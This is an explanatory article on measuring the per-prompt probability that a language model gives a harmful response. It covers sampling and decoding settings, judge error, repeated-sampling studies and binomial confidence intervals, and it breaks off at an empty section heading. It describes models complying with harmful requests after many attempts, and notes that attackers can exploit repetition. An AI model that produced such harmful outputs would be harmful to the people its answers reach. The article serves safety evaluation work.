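# Estimating the probability that a prompt draws a harmful response from a language model

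## What the probability of a harmful response to one prompt is

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, draws its response to a prompt at random from an enormous range of possible responses. The same request, sent twice to the same model, may get a refusal the first time and usable instructions for fraud the second. Every prompt therefore has some probability of drawing a harmful response. Developers train their models to make that probability small, but most safety testers don't estimate how small it is for a particular prompt. They send each prompt once, or a handful of times, and record whether the model refused.

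Even a small probability of a harmful response matters when a model answers many requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful response, the model produces one harmful response a day on average.

### How a model generates a response

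A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as a loop. The program computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token at random according to them, and appends it to the text. It repeats these steps until it draws a special end-of-text token or the response reaches a length limit.

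Each draw depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, … y_L:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_L | x, y₁, … y_(L−1))

Whoever runs the model can change the token probabilities before each draw. The best-known control is the temperature, T. The program divides every score by T before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If two tokens have probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, setting T = 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01, and setting T = 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The appendix to *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on computing guaranteed bounds for model outputs, notes that sampling approaches always picking the most likely token as T falls towards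 zero, and approaches picking every token with equal probability as T grows without bound.

At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a drawback of the method. Cut-offs do remove tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes it, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen threshold, so the set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and larger when it is spread out. (The "p" in the name is that threshold, not the harm probability p below.) The temperature, cut-offs, length limit and system prompt (the operator's standing instruction to the model) together make up the decoding settings.

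### The harm probability, on a small tree

Somebody or something has to decide which responses count as harmful. Call it the judge: a person, a trained classifier or another language model that reads a response and labels it harmful or not. The harm probability p is then the total probability of all the responses that the judge would label harmful:

p = Σ P(y | x), summed over every response y that the judge labels harmful

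Equivalently, p is the chance that the judge labels the next sampled response harmful. Angell and colleagues call this probability query-risk, and Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) call it harmful reachability in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*.

As a simplified example of how the sum works, suppose every response to a particular harmful request is two tokens long. The first token is "Sorry", "Well" or "Sure", and the second determines whether the model refuses or complies.

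| First token | Second token | Probability of the response | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (0.90) | "no" (0.99) | 0.891 | harmless |
| "Sorry" (0.90) | "but" (0.01) | 0.009 | harmful |
| "Well" (0.08) | "no" (0.75) | 0.060 | harmless |
| "Well" (0.08) | "first" (0.25) | 0.020 | harmful |
| "Sure" (0.02) | "no" (0.10) | 0.002 | harmless |
| "Sure" (0.02) | "first" (0.90) | 0.018 | harmful |

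The probabilities in the harmful rows add up to p = 0.009 + 0.020 + 0.018 = 0.047, or about one harmful response in 21. Almost a fifth of this probability comes from responses that open with an apology.

The table for a real model is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens, there are around 10^601 possible strings. The sum is still well defined, so p has an exact value, which sampling can estimate.

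Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step. In the toy model it produces "Sorry", then "no", on every run, so a tester who uses only greedy decoding sees one of the six possible paths. Kapoor and colleagues give an example tree in which the greedy path ends in a refusal but the harmful branches have a total probability of 0.28. They also tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. No model gave a harmful greedy response to any request, but the probability of harmful continuations, computed over a truncated version of the tree, ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B.

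Greedy decoding doesn't always produce the most likely response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations, so each full response starting with A has probability 0.3. B has a continuation with probability 0.9, so that full response has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A and misses the more likely response.

The settings change p. In the toy model, T = 0.5 cuts p from 0.047 to about 0.0014, and T = 2 raises it to about 0.22. A top-p threshold of 0.95 removes "Sure" and the "Sorry, but" branch and leaves p at about 0.020. A threshold of 0.85 leaves only "Sorry, no", so p is exactly zero. Changing the temperature alone can't make p zero if the judge would label at least one string within the length limit harmful, because that string keeps some probability.

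A higher temperature does not always mean more harm. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models at four temperatures, five times at each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But across the models, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because the responses there were less coherent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found something similar with the older Llama 2 chat models. The average chance of a harmful response stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, even though p fell for many prompts and rose slightly from near zero for others.

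### Why samples behave like coin tosses

Send the same prompt n times under the same settings, each time in a fresh conversation. Each response is harmful with probability p, whatever the other responses were. That is n tosses of a coin that lands on "harmful" with chance p, and the number of harmful responses, X, follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n responses are harmful. The average count of harmful responses is np, and the standard deviation is the square root of np(1 − p). The natural estimate of p is the observed share, X/n. This method is plain sampling, which researchers call naive Monte Carlo.

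The toy model gives a harmful response to the prompt about once in 21 attempts. If a tester sends the prompt 20 times, there is a 38% chance of no harmful responses, a 38% chance of exactly one, and a 24% chance of two or more. If the tester sends it 100 times, the average number of harmful responses is 4.7, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%.

The coin-toss model is unusually safe for a statistical assumption because the program draws each response with fresh random numbers. It still fails if the tester replays the same random seed, because the n tosses are then copies of one toss, or if a provider updates the model or its settings during the experiment, because later tosses then use a different coin. A judge that is itself a sampled language model may label the same response differently on different days, but the tosses stay independent, and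 p now weights each response by the chance that the judge labels it harmful. Even temperature 0 is not perfectly repeatable. Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, changed label across five runs at temperature 0, and attributed this to rounding in the graphics processors' arithmetic and to noise in the judge.

### Quantities that are easy to mistake for p

The greedy result is the easiest to distinguish from p, because it is only a yes or no on whether one response is harmful. Either answer is compatible with almost any value of p.

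Safety benchmarks usually report an attack success rate, which in its basic form is the share of prompts on a list that draw a harmful response when the tester sends each one once. On average, this rate equals the mean of the harm probabilities over the list, so it describes the list as a whole. A rate of 5% could come from a model that responds harmfully to every prompt one time in 20, or from one that always responds harmfully to 5% of the prompts and never to the others. One sample per prompt cannot distinguish these two models, although with enough repeated attempts every prompt would draw a harmful response from the first model, and only 5% of the prompts would from the second.

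Other papers use the same name for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response at least once in N attempts. For one prompt, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly with N. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of p = 0.01, where 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of drawing at least one harmful response, although the chance per attempt is still 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that confused the two measures, in which researchers gave one method 392 attempts per prompt and its rival only one, then declared the first more effective.

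A different quantity is the chance that a randomly drawn prompt causes a failure. Angell and colleagues contrast their own work with that of Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who draw the prompt at random from a distribution and then generate the output deterministically. Only the prompt is random in that setup, whereas p is defined for a fixed prompt and a random response. In deployment, both the prompt and the response are random.

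### What p belongs to

The probability of a harmful response, p, is defined for a combination of model, prompt, decoding settings and judge, so a reported value is ambiguous if any of these is left out. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning can change p by several orders of magnitude. A short length limit can cut a response off before the harmful part begins. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, p also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning or only the answer.

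Outside testers cannot always choose the sampling settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature, top-p or top-k value a user sends. Testers can measure p for such a model only under the provider's own settings.

The judge needs the most scrutiny of the four, since its labels are the data. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores responses in five steps from 0 to 1, and counted 0.75 and above as harmful. With the same judge, a threshold of 0.5 would have defined a different p. Switching judges can also change the result substantially. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each and measured the share of requests for which at least one response succeeded. It was 100% with a judge that only checks for the absence of stock refusal phrases, 80%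 with a trained classifier and 50% with a language model following a scoring guide. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the responses that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

Plain sampling estimates the probability that the judge labels a response harmful, and what people want to know is the probability that the response is harmful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes out the link for judges that grade correct answers, and the same formula holds for harm. If h is the true probability of a harmful response, then

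p = (share of harmful responses the judge catches) · h + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) · (1 − h)

A judge's false alarms set a minimum for the measured rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a prompt with a true rate of one in 10,000 will have a measured rate of about one in 100, however many samples the tester draws. Misses lower the measured rate, so if a judge has no false alarms but misses half of the harmful responses, the measured rate will be half the true rate.

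When harm is rare, false alarms are a much bigger problem than misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, shows that the relative error from misses stays the same however rare the violation is, while the relative error from false alarms grows in proportion to the violation's rarity. A tester also can't assume that a respected judge is accurate enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and found them on average only slightly better than a coin flip. Responses to plain, unaltered requests may well be easier to label, but a judge's accuracy on an ordinary test set is weak evidence of its accuracy on a harmful response that occurs once in 10,000.

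## What repeated sampling of the same prompts has found

### Ten thousand responses to each prompt

StrongREJECT is a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Angell and colleagues sent each of its 313 requests 10,000 times to five small open-weight models, at temperature 1.0. They added no jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. For comparison, they generated one greedy response to each request. They judged the responses with a small language model that StrongREJECT's creators had trained for that purpose.

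| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy response | Prompts with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of prompts rises from five to about 232 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from one to 56 for Olmo, the safest of the five models on both measures.

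The right-hand column gives the at-least-once rate for N = 10,000 attempts. This rate is roughly the share of prompts whose harm probability p is above 1/N, because a prompt with p = 1/N has a 63% chance of drawing at least one harmful response in N attempts, and that chance rises quickly for larger p and falls quickly for smaller p. In a smaller run with 100 of the prompts and 100 samples each, Angell and colleagues got at least one harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B to 11% of the prompts. Together, the two runs suggest that for this model about a tenth of the prompts have a harm probability above one in 100, about a quarter have one below one in 10,000, and the rest lie in between. A tester who sends each prompt once will miss almost all of the prompts in the middle group.

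Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also drew 10,000 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, to get reference values for testing a faster method. On selected StrongREJECT prompts, they measured harm probabilities of 3.8% for hate and harassment, 2.6% for disinformation and 0.25% for illegal goods. These probabilities differ by as much as a factor of 15, though all are fairly high by the standard of the larger experiment.

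Drawing 10,000 samples per prompt also gives the judge 10,000 chances to wrongly flag a harmless response. If it did so once in 10,000 responses on average, about 63% of prompts would appear to draw a harmful response from a model that never produced one. The judge flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 responses for 82% of the prompts, so unless its false alarms cluster on a few prompts, it wrongly flags at most about one of Olmo's responses in 50,000. But it could make more mistakes on another model's text. The 99.5% for Llama 3.2 1B is the most doubtful result, because a model that small is likely to produce more garbled responses at temperature 1.0.

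Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2. When they sent each request only once, none of their three judges counted any response as harmful, so even the 42% they found by hand after 100 attempts is a large increase. They leave open how much of the increase comes from incoherent text that the judges counted as harmful, but the hand reading suggests that much of it is real.

The responses counted as harmful vary in severity. The StrongREJECT judge grades how much a response would help a malicious user, and the threshold of 0.75 includes responses one step below full assistance. Angell and colleagues print one response, to a request about forged passports, that scored exactly 0.75. It first warns that forgery is illegal and then offers "general steps".

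### The safer model depends on the number of attempts

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied on the greedy test. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama gave harmful responses to 11% of prompts and Qwen to 17%. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per prompt, and after 10,000 the figures were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, for 20 of 100 prompts, model A has a 1% chance of responding harmfully on each attempt, and that it never responds harmfully to the other 80. Model B has a 0.05% chance on each attempt for 80 of the prompts, and never responds harmfully to the other 20. After 100 attempts per prompt, A has given a harmful response to about 13 prompts and B to about 4. After 1,000 attempts per prompt, A has reached its limit of 20 and B is at about 31.

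Model A produces five times as many harmful responses per request as model B, so it is the worse choice for a service whose users mostly ask once, but model B is worse if an attacker can repeat each request thousands of times. A benchmark that reports results for only one number of attempts gives more weight to one of these concerns, and this is often left unstated.

### Stress tests, and what they count as failure

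Engineers test electronics by running them under heat or vibration until faults appear. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this idea to language models, with repeated sampling and raised sampling temperatures as the stress. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) is a shorter report on the same project. In the first round, Broadwater drew 100 responses per prompt at each of three temperatures from Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B. The average failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

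The judge, GPT-4o mini, gave each response one label, and these rates count every label except "safe and coherent" as a failure, so they are not probabilities of harm. Gibberish counted as a failure, and so did a response that contained nothing dangerous but never explicitly refused. The judge's instructions required it to mark even a safe, ethical or academic treatment of a harmful request as a "non-refusal" unless the response also turned the request down.

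The definition makes a large difference. In a second round, Broadwater drew 100 responses at temperature 0 to each of 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark built around the risk categories in regulations and company policies. For two of the four models, Broadwater splits the failures by type:

| Label | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
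| Gibberish | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Only about a sixth of the failures of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were harmful responses, and just over a quarter of Gemma's were. Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS if everything counts, 4 times as often if only harmful responses count, and 11 times as often if non-refusals count and gibberish does not. The 5.5% from the first round is therefore only an upper limit on Gemma's average harm probability for those prompts, under that judge. (Its closeness to the 5.4% in the table means nothing, since the prompts and the definitions both differ.)

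Failures at temperature 0 are also weak evidence of randomness, because a model at that setting gives nearly the same response every time. The 5.5% could come largely from a few prompts that always fail. Broadwater's three-sample tests partly support this, since several prompts failed all three times and most never failed.

Broadwater's main argument is that testing each prompt only a few times hides differences between models. With three samples per prompt, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma scored 0.978, which look almost equal. But averaging over 100 samples per prompt instead of three estimates the same quantity, only more precisely. Under the paper's own scoring rule, with 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for a non-refusal and 0 for anything else, the rates in the table imply scores of about 0.92 and 0.88. These are too far below the three-sample scores for chance to explain, so most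 of the difference must come from something other than the number of samples, perhaps a difference in how the two runs were scored.

Broadwater's companion paper has a related problem. It describes the failure probability itself as rising from near zero as the number of samples grows. Drawing more samples raises the share of prompts with at least one failure, but it doesn't raise or lower the average failure rate. The two papers also give different sizes for what appears to be the same prompt set, about 90 prompts in one and about 225 in the other.

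These objections don't undermine the finding that, for all four models, fewer prompts produced no failures in 100 samples than in three. The companion paper also reports that models changed rank under repeated sampling, but GPT-OSS does better than Gemma on both measures, so the experiment by Angell and colleagues is better evidence for that claim.

### What temperature changes

Higher temperatures did not consistently raise the failure rates in Broadwater's second round. The rates for GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen2.5 7B barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to about 3%. Harmful responses and non-refusals together made up only 1.7% of GPT-OSS's responses at temperature 0, so most of that fall must have come from fewer gibberish responses.

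Higher temperatures make a single test less reliable. In Larsen's experiment, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

Many of the label changes in that experiment were between refusal and partial compliance, a middle label that Larsen's judge could assign. Across all temperatures, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. The changes were also concentrated in requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Responses were unstable for 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text and for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

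Larsen also estimated that an attacker would need a median of two attempts with prompts that drew full compliance at least once. The median leaves out prompts that drew no full compliance in the study but would have with more attempts. With 20 responses per prompt, the lowest rate above zero that the study could record was one in 20, so a prompt with a harm probability of one in 1,000 would almost always have counted as safe.

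The same limit applies to both authors' advice on sample sizes. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and ten or more for deployment decisions. Broadwater finds that estimates settle after 20 to 50 samples. These sample sizes may be enough for failures that happen several percent of the time. But a prompt with p = 1/1,000 has a 95% chance of producing no harmful response in 50 attempts, so its estimate will usually settle at zero.

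### Larger and closed models

The 10,000-sample experiment covered models of at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. None of the models wrote out its reasoning before answering, and every test was a single request with no follow-up. Angell and colleagues chose these limits to save computing time. Commercial services may run separate filters that block a request or a response, so a user's chance of receiving harmful text can be lower than the model's chance of generating it.

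There is much less evidence for closed models. Broadwater's second round included GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which gave at least one response that the judge labelled harmful even in the three-sample test.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 with 25 variations of each harmful prompt. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.4% of the variations, and GPT-4.1 with 5.3%. GPT-4o complied with at least one variation of 27.7% of the original prompts. If every variation had the same 4.4% chance of compliance, that figure would be about 67%, so the compliance must be concentrated in a minority of prompts. Because the wording changed with every attempt, the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of random sampling.

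*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) examines whether a model that has refused a large request will grant a smaller one, and it includes the most recent closed models in these studies. To find suitable prompts, Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts once each to six models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whenever a model refused a prompt outside the clearly harmful group, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times in fresh conversations. Of about 4,500 such combinations of model and prompt, 399 went on to the main test because the four new replies included both a refusal and a non-refusal.

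So refusals by recent commercial models also vary from one sample to the next at the settings ordinary users get. But the prompts Jordan repeated were benign or controversial, and answering them is not necessarily harmful. Jordan sent each of the 601 clearly harmful prompts to each model only once, and one sample per prompt is too few to reveal a harm probability of one in 100, let alone one in 10,000.

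## Confidence intervals and the number of samples they require

If a tester sends a prompt 20 times and gets one harmful response, the natural estimate of the harm probability p is 0.05. But a prompt with p = 0.01 would give exactly one harmful response about 17% of the time, and one with p = 0.2 would do so about 6% of the time, so the data fit a wide range of values of p. A confidence interval puts limits on that range.

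### What a confidence interval means

A confidence interval comes from a rule that turns the number of harmful responses, k, into a lower limit L_k and an upper limit U_k. The count varies from one experiment to the next, so the limits vary too, while p stays fixed. The interval coverage of the rule is the share of repeated experiments in which the limits enclose p. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, write it as a sum of binomial probabilities:

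interval coverage = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k for which L_k ≤ p ≤ U_k

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true probability p at least 95% of the time, whatever the value of p. Some popular rules for computing the interval fall well short of this.

The 95% describes the rule for computing intervals, not any single interval it produces. In the toy model, where p is 0.047, a tester who draws 20 responses will occasionally get four harmful ones. The Clopper-Pearson rule, explained below, then gives an interval from 0.057 to 0.437. This interval does not contain p, so it would be wrong to say that it has a 95% chance of doing so. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this mistake the "fundamental confidence fallacy". A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found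 similar misreadings in every group studied, including people with long experience.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. However narrow it is, it makes no allowance for the judge's false alarms and misses.

### Four ways to compute the limits

In the formulas below, p̂ is the observed share k/n, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The Wald interval is the one in most textbooks. It treats the observed share as if it followed a bell curve centred on p, and estimates the width of the curve from the data:

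p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For one harmful response in 20, the square root is 0.049 and the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The problem is worse when k is zero, because the interval shrinks to the single point zero. In the toy model, 20 responses include no harmful one 38% of the time, and the interval then always misses p. Overall, the interval contains p in 62% of experiments.

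Coverage does not improve steadily as the number of samples grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for p = 0.005 the interval's coverage is 94.5% with 591 samples and 79.2% with 592. When exactly one of n responses is harmful, the interval's upper limit is about 2.96/n. At 592 samples this limit falls just below 0.005, so the interval misses p in every experiment with one harmful response, about 15% of the total.

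*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using the Wald interval for small tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical basis for the bell curve.) In the paper's simulations, 95% Wald intervals from 100 samples contained the true value 92.5% of the time, averaged over true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The interval does much worse when harm is rare. If the true probability is 0.01, a 95% Wald interval from 100 samples contains it only about 63% of the time.

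The Wilson interval, from 1927, also relies on the bell curve, but it takes the width of the curve from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed share. It keeps every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For one harmful response in 20 samples, the interval is about 0.01 to 0.24. Its limits always stay between 0 and 1, and its width remains sensible when k is zero. It is less reliable when p is very small. With one harmful response, the lower limit is about 0.18/n, so if p is just below that, a single harmful response makes the interval miss p. Brown and colleagues report coverage of 83.8% at that point. With 10,000 samples, this drop in coverage occurs when p is about one in 57,000. These misses err on the side of caution, because the whole interval lies above p.

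The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the p at which k or more harmful responses would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the p at which k or fewer would. For one in 20, the equations are

1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.025 for the lower limit, which gives 0.001

(1 − p)^20 + 20p(1 − p)^19 = 0.025 for the upper limit, which gives 0.249

The interval's coverage is at least 95% for every p and every n. It is usually higher, because the count is a whole number and the probability in each tail is rarely exactly 2.5%. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" for this reason. They advise against it unless the guarantee is essential, and note that better exact methods exist even then. Nazeri and colleagues, who apply it to the harm probability of a single prompt, object instead that the limits jump with each new harmful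 response. But when harm is rare, one more harmful response is a lot of new evidence, so the limits should move.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the test. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1), because updating it only requires adding the observed counts to a and b. After k harmful responses in n, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of this new distribution to its 97.5% point. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), one harmful response in 20 gives an interval of about 0.012 to 0.238. With the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1, the interval is 0.005 to 0.211.

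This interval does have a 95% probability of containing p, provided the prior is right. A uniform prior is a strange choice for a safety-trained model, since it assigns a 99% probability to p being above one in 100. The prior matters most when there are few harmful responses. When the tester has seen no harmful responses, the formula still puts the lower limit above zero, so the interval excludes any p below that limit. Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to zero in that case.

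Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Beta interval with a uniform prior. Their main simulation favored the Beta interval because they drew the true values from the uniform distribution it assumes. In further runs with other distributions, the Beta interval's coverage was generally at least as high as that of the Wald interval, but the Wald interval's coverage is poor.

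| 95% interval | 1 harmful in 20 | 10 harmful in 10,000 | Interval coverage for p = 0.047, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.00038 to 0.0016 | 62% |
| Wilson | 0.009 to 0.236 | 0.00054 to 0.0018 | 93% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.001 to 0.249 | 0.00048 to 0.0018 | 99% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.012 to 0.238 | 0.00055 to 0.0018 | 93% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.005 to 0.211 | 0.00051 to 0.0018 | 99% |

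The choice of formula matters a great deal with zero or one harmful response but hardly matters with 10, except that the Wald interval is still too low. Of the intervals in the table, Clopper-Pearson is the safest for a claim that others will rely on, because its coverage guarantee needs no assumption about p.

Even the 10,000-sample interval is wide in relative terms. Its upper limit is almost four times its lower limit, so the tester knows only that p is between about one in 2,100 and one in 540.

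### Why the error has to be relative

Pollsters usually plan for a fixed margin of error, such as plus or minus four percentage points, which takes about 600 samples when p is near one half. McGrath and Burke show that with the same 600 samples, the Wald interval for a rare event contains p in 45% of experiments when p = 1/1,000 and in 6% when p = 1/10,000, because most experiments produce no events.

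Even a much tighter fixed margin is too wide for rare events. McGrath and Burke also consider a margin of 0.0004, which takes six million samples if the researcher plans for p near one half. If a prompt draws a harmful response one time in a million, the interval then runs from 0 to about 0.0004. For a model that received that prompt a million times a day, the interval would correspond to anywhere from 0 to about 400 harmful responses a day, when the true average is one.

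The error therefore has to be measured against p itself. The observed share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing this by p gives the relative standard error, r:

r = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of samples:

n = (1 − p)/(p · r²)

| Harm probability | Samples for r = 50% | Samples for r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 400 | about 10,000 |
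| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 40,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 4 million | about 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 4 billion | about 100 billion (10^11) |

When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, and the formula reduces to np ≈ 1/r². The precision therefore depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of harmful responses. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 harmful responses, and one of 50% requires four. At 1,000 responses a second, 10^11 responses to one prompt would take about three years.

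McGrath and Burke use a slightly different measure, the relative margin of error, which is half the width of the 95% interval divided by p. It is 1.96 times the relative standard error, so a 10% margin needs nearly four times as many samples as a 10% relative standard error. When p is one in 10,000, that is 3.8 million samples. They recommend margins between 10% and 50%. A 50% margin at the same p takes about 150,000 samples, which would contain about 15 harmful responses on average.

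They also find that the Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals perform similarly once the sample is large enough for a useful relative margin, though small differences remain. To keep coverage between 94% and 96% at p = 1/10,000, with a relative margin of at most 50%, the Wilson interval needs 290,000 samples, the Wald interval 740,000 and Clopper-Pearson about a million. But Clopper-Pearson falls short of this standard with fewer samples because it contains the true value more than 96% of the time, which a safety tester may not mind.

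The formula also gives the precision of existing measurements. Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per prompt. Their measured probability of 3.8% for hate and harassment has a relative standard error of about 5%, and their 0.25% for illegal goods has one of about 20%. Angell and colleagues use 10,000 samples per prompt as the reference for testing a faster method, which they say can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, the reference sample contains one harmful response on average and has a relative standard error of 100%, so it is a weak check for any single prompt. Reducing the error to 10% for 313 such prompts would take 313 million responses per model, compared with the 3.1 million they drew.

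Planning a sample size this way requires a guess at p, the unknown quantity. McGrath and Burke suggest using past experience to guess its order of magnitude. A tester can instead fix the number of harmful responses rather than the number of samples. A tester who keeps sampling until the 100th harmful response will have a relative standard error of about 10% whatever p is. If this takes N responses, the unbiased estimate of p is 99/(N − 1).

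### When the samples are not independent

All of these formulas assume that each response is a fresh draw with the same p. Some services store responses and return the stored copy when a request is repeated. Suppose that 10,000 responses consist of 1,000 draws, each returned ten times, and that 10 of the 10,000 are harmful. The tester has seen one harmful draw in 1,000, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.000025 to 0.0056. Treating the copies as separate draws gives 0.00048 to 0.0018, which is far too narrow. Many providers store only the model's processing of the prompt to save computing time. This does not cause the same problem, because the program still draws each response afresh.

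Deleting repeated texts can make harm look more common than it is, because a model may produce the same one-line refusal thousands of times in independent draws. Long identical responses are better evidence of copying, because independent draws are usually very unlikely to produce them.

If a provider updates the model partway through a test, the observed share of harmful responses estimates an average of the old and new harm probabilities, and the interval may describe neither version. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, identifies this kind of drift as a threat to tests whose stopping point depends on the results so far. A tester can look for drift by comparing early and late responses. If p is constant, 10 harmful responses would all fall in the same half of a run only about once in 500 runs, so such a split suggests that p changed. This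 comparison will miss smaller changes, so it helps to record the model version and date of each response.

Repeating a request within one conversation also breaks the independence assumption, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input and a refusal may make another refusal more likely. If each conversation has m turns and the labels of any two turns have correlation ρ, the variance of the observed share is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the binomial value. With 1,000 conversations of 10 turns each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 10,000 responses give about the same precision as 1,800 independent ones. In simulations of grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group reached the intended interval coverage at every sample size, but they had also used that model to generate the data. Pooling responses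 to different prompts causes a similar problem.

When the samples are repeated turns in one conversation, a wider interval does not fully correct the estimate. The second turn's prompt includes the first exchange, so its harm probability is a different quantity from p. Starting a new conversation for every sample avoids both this problem and the correlation between samples that the wider interval is meant to account for.

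### Stopping when the count looks good

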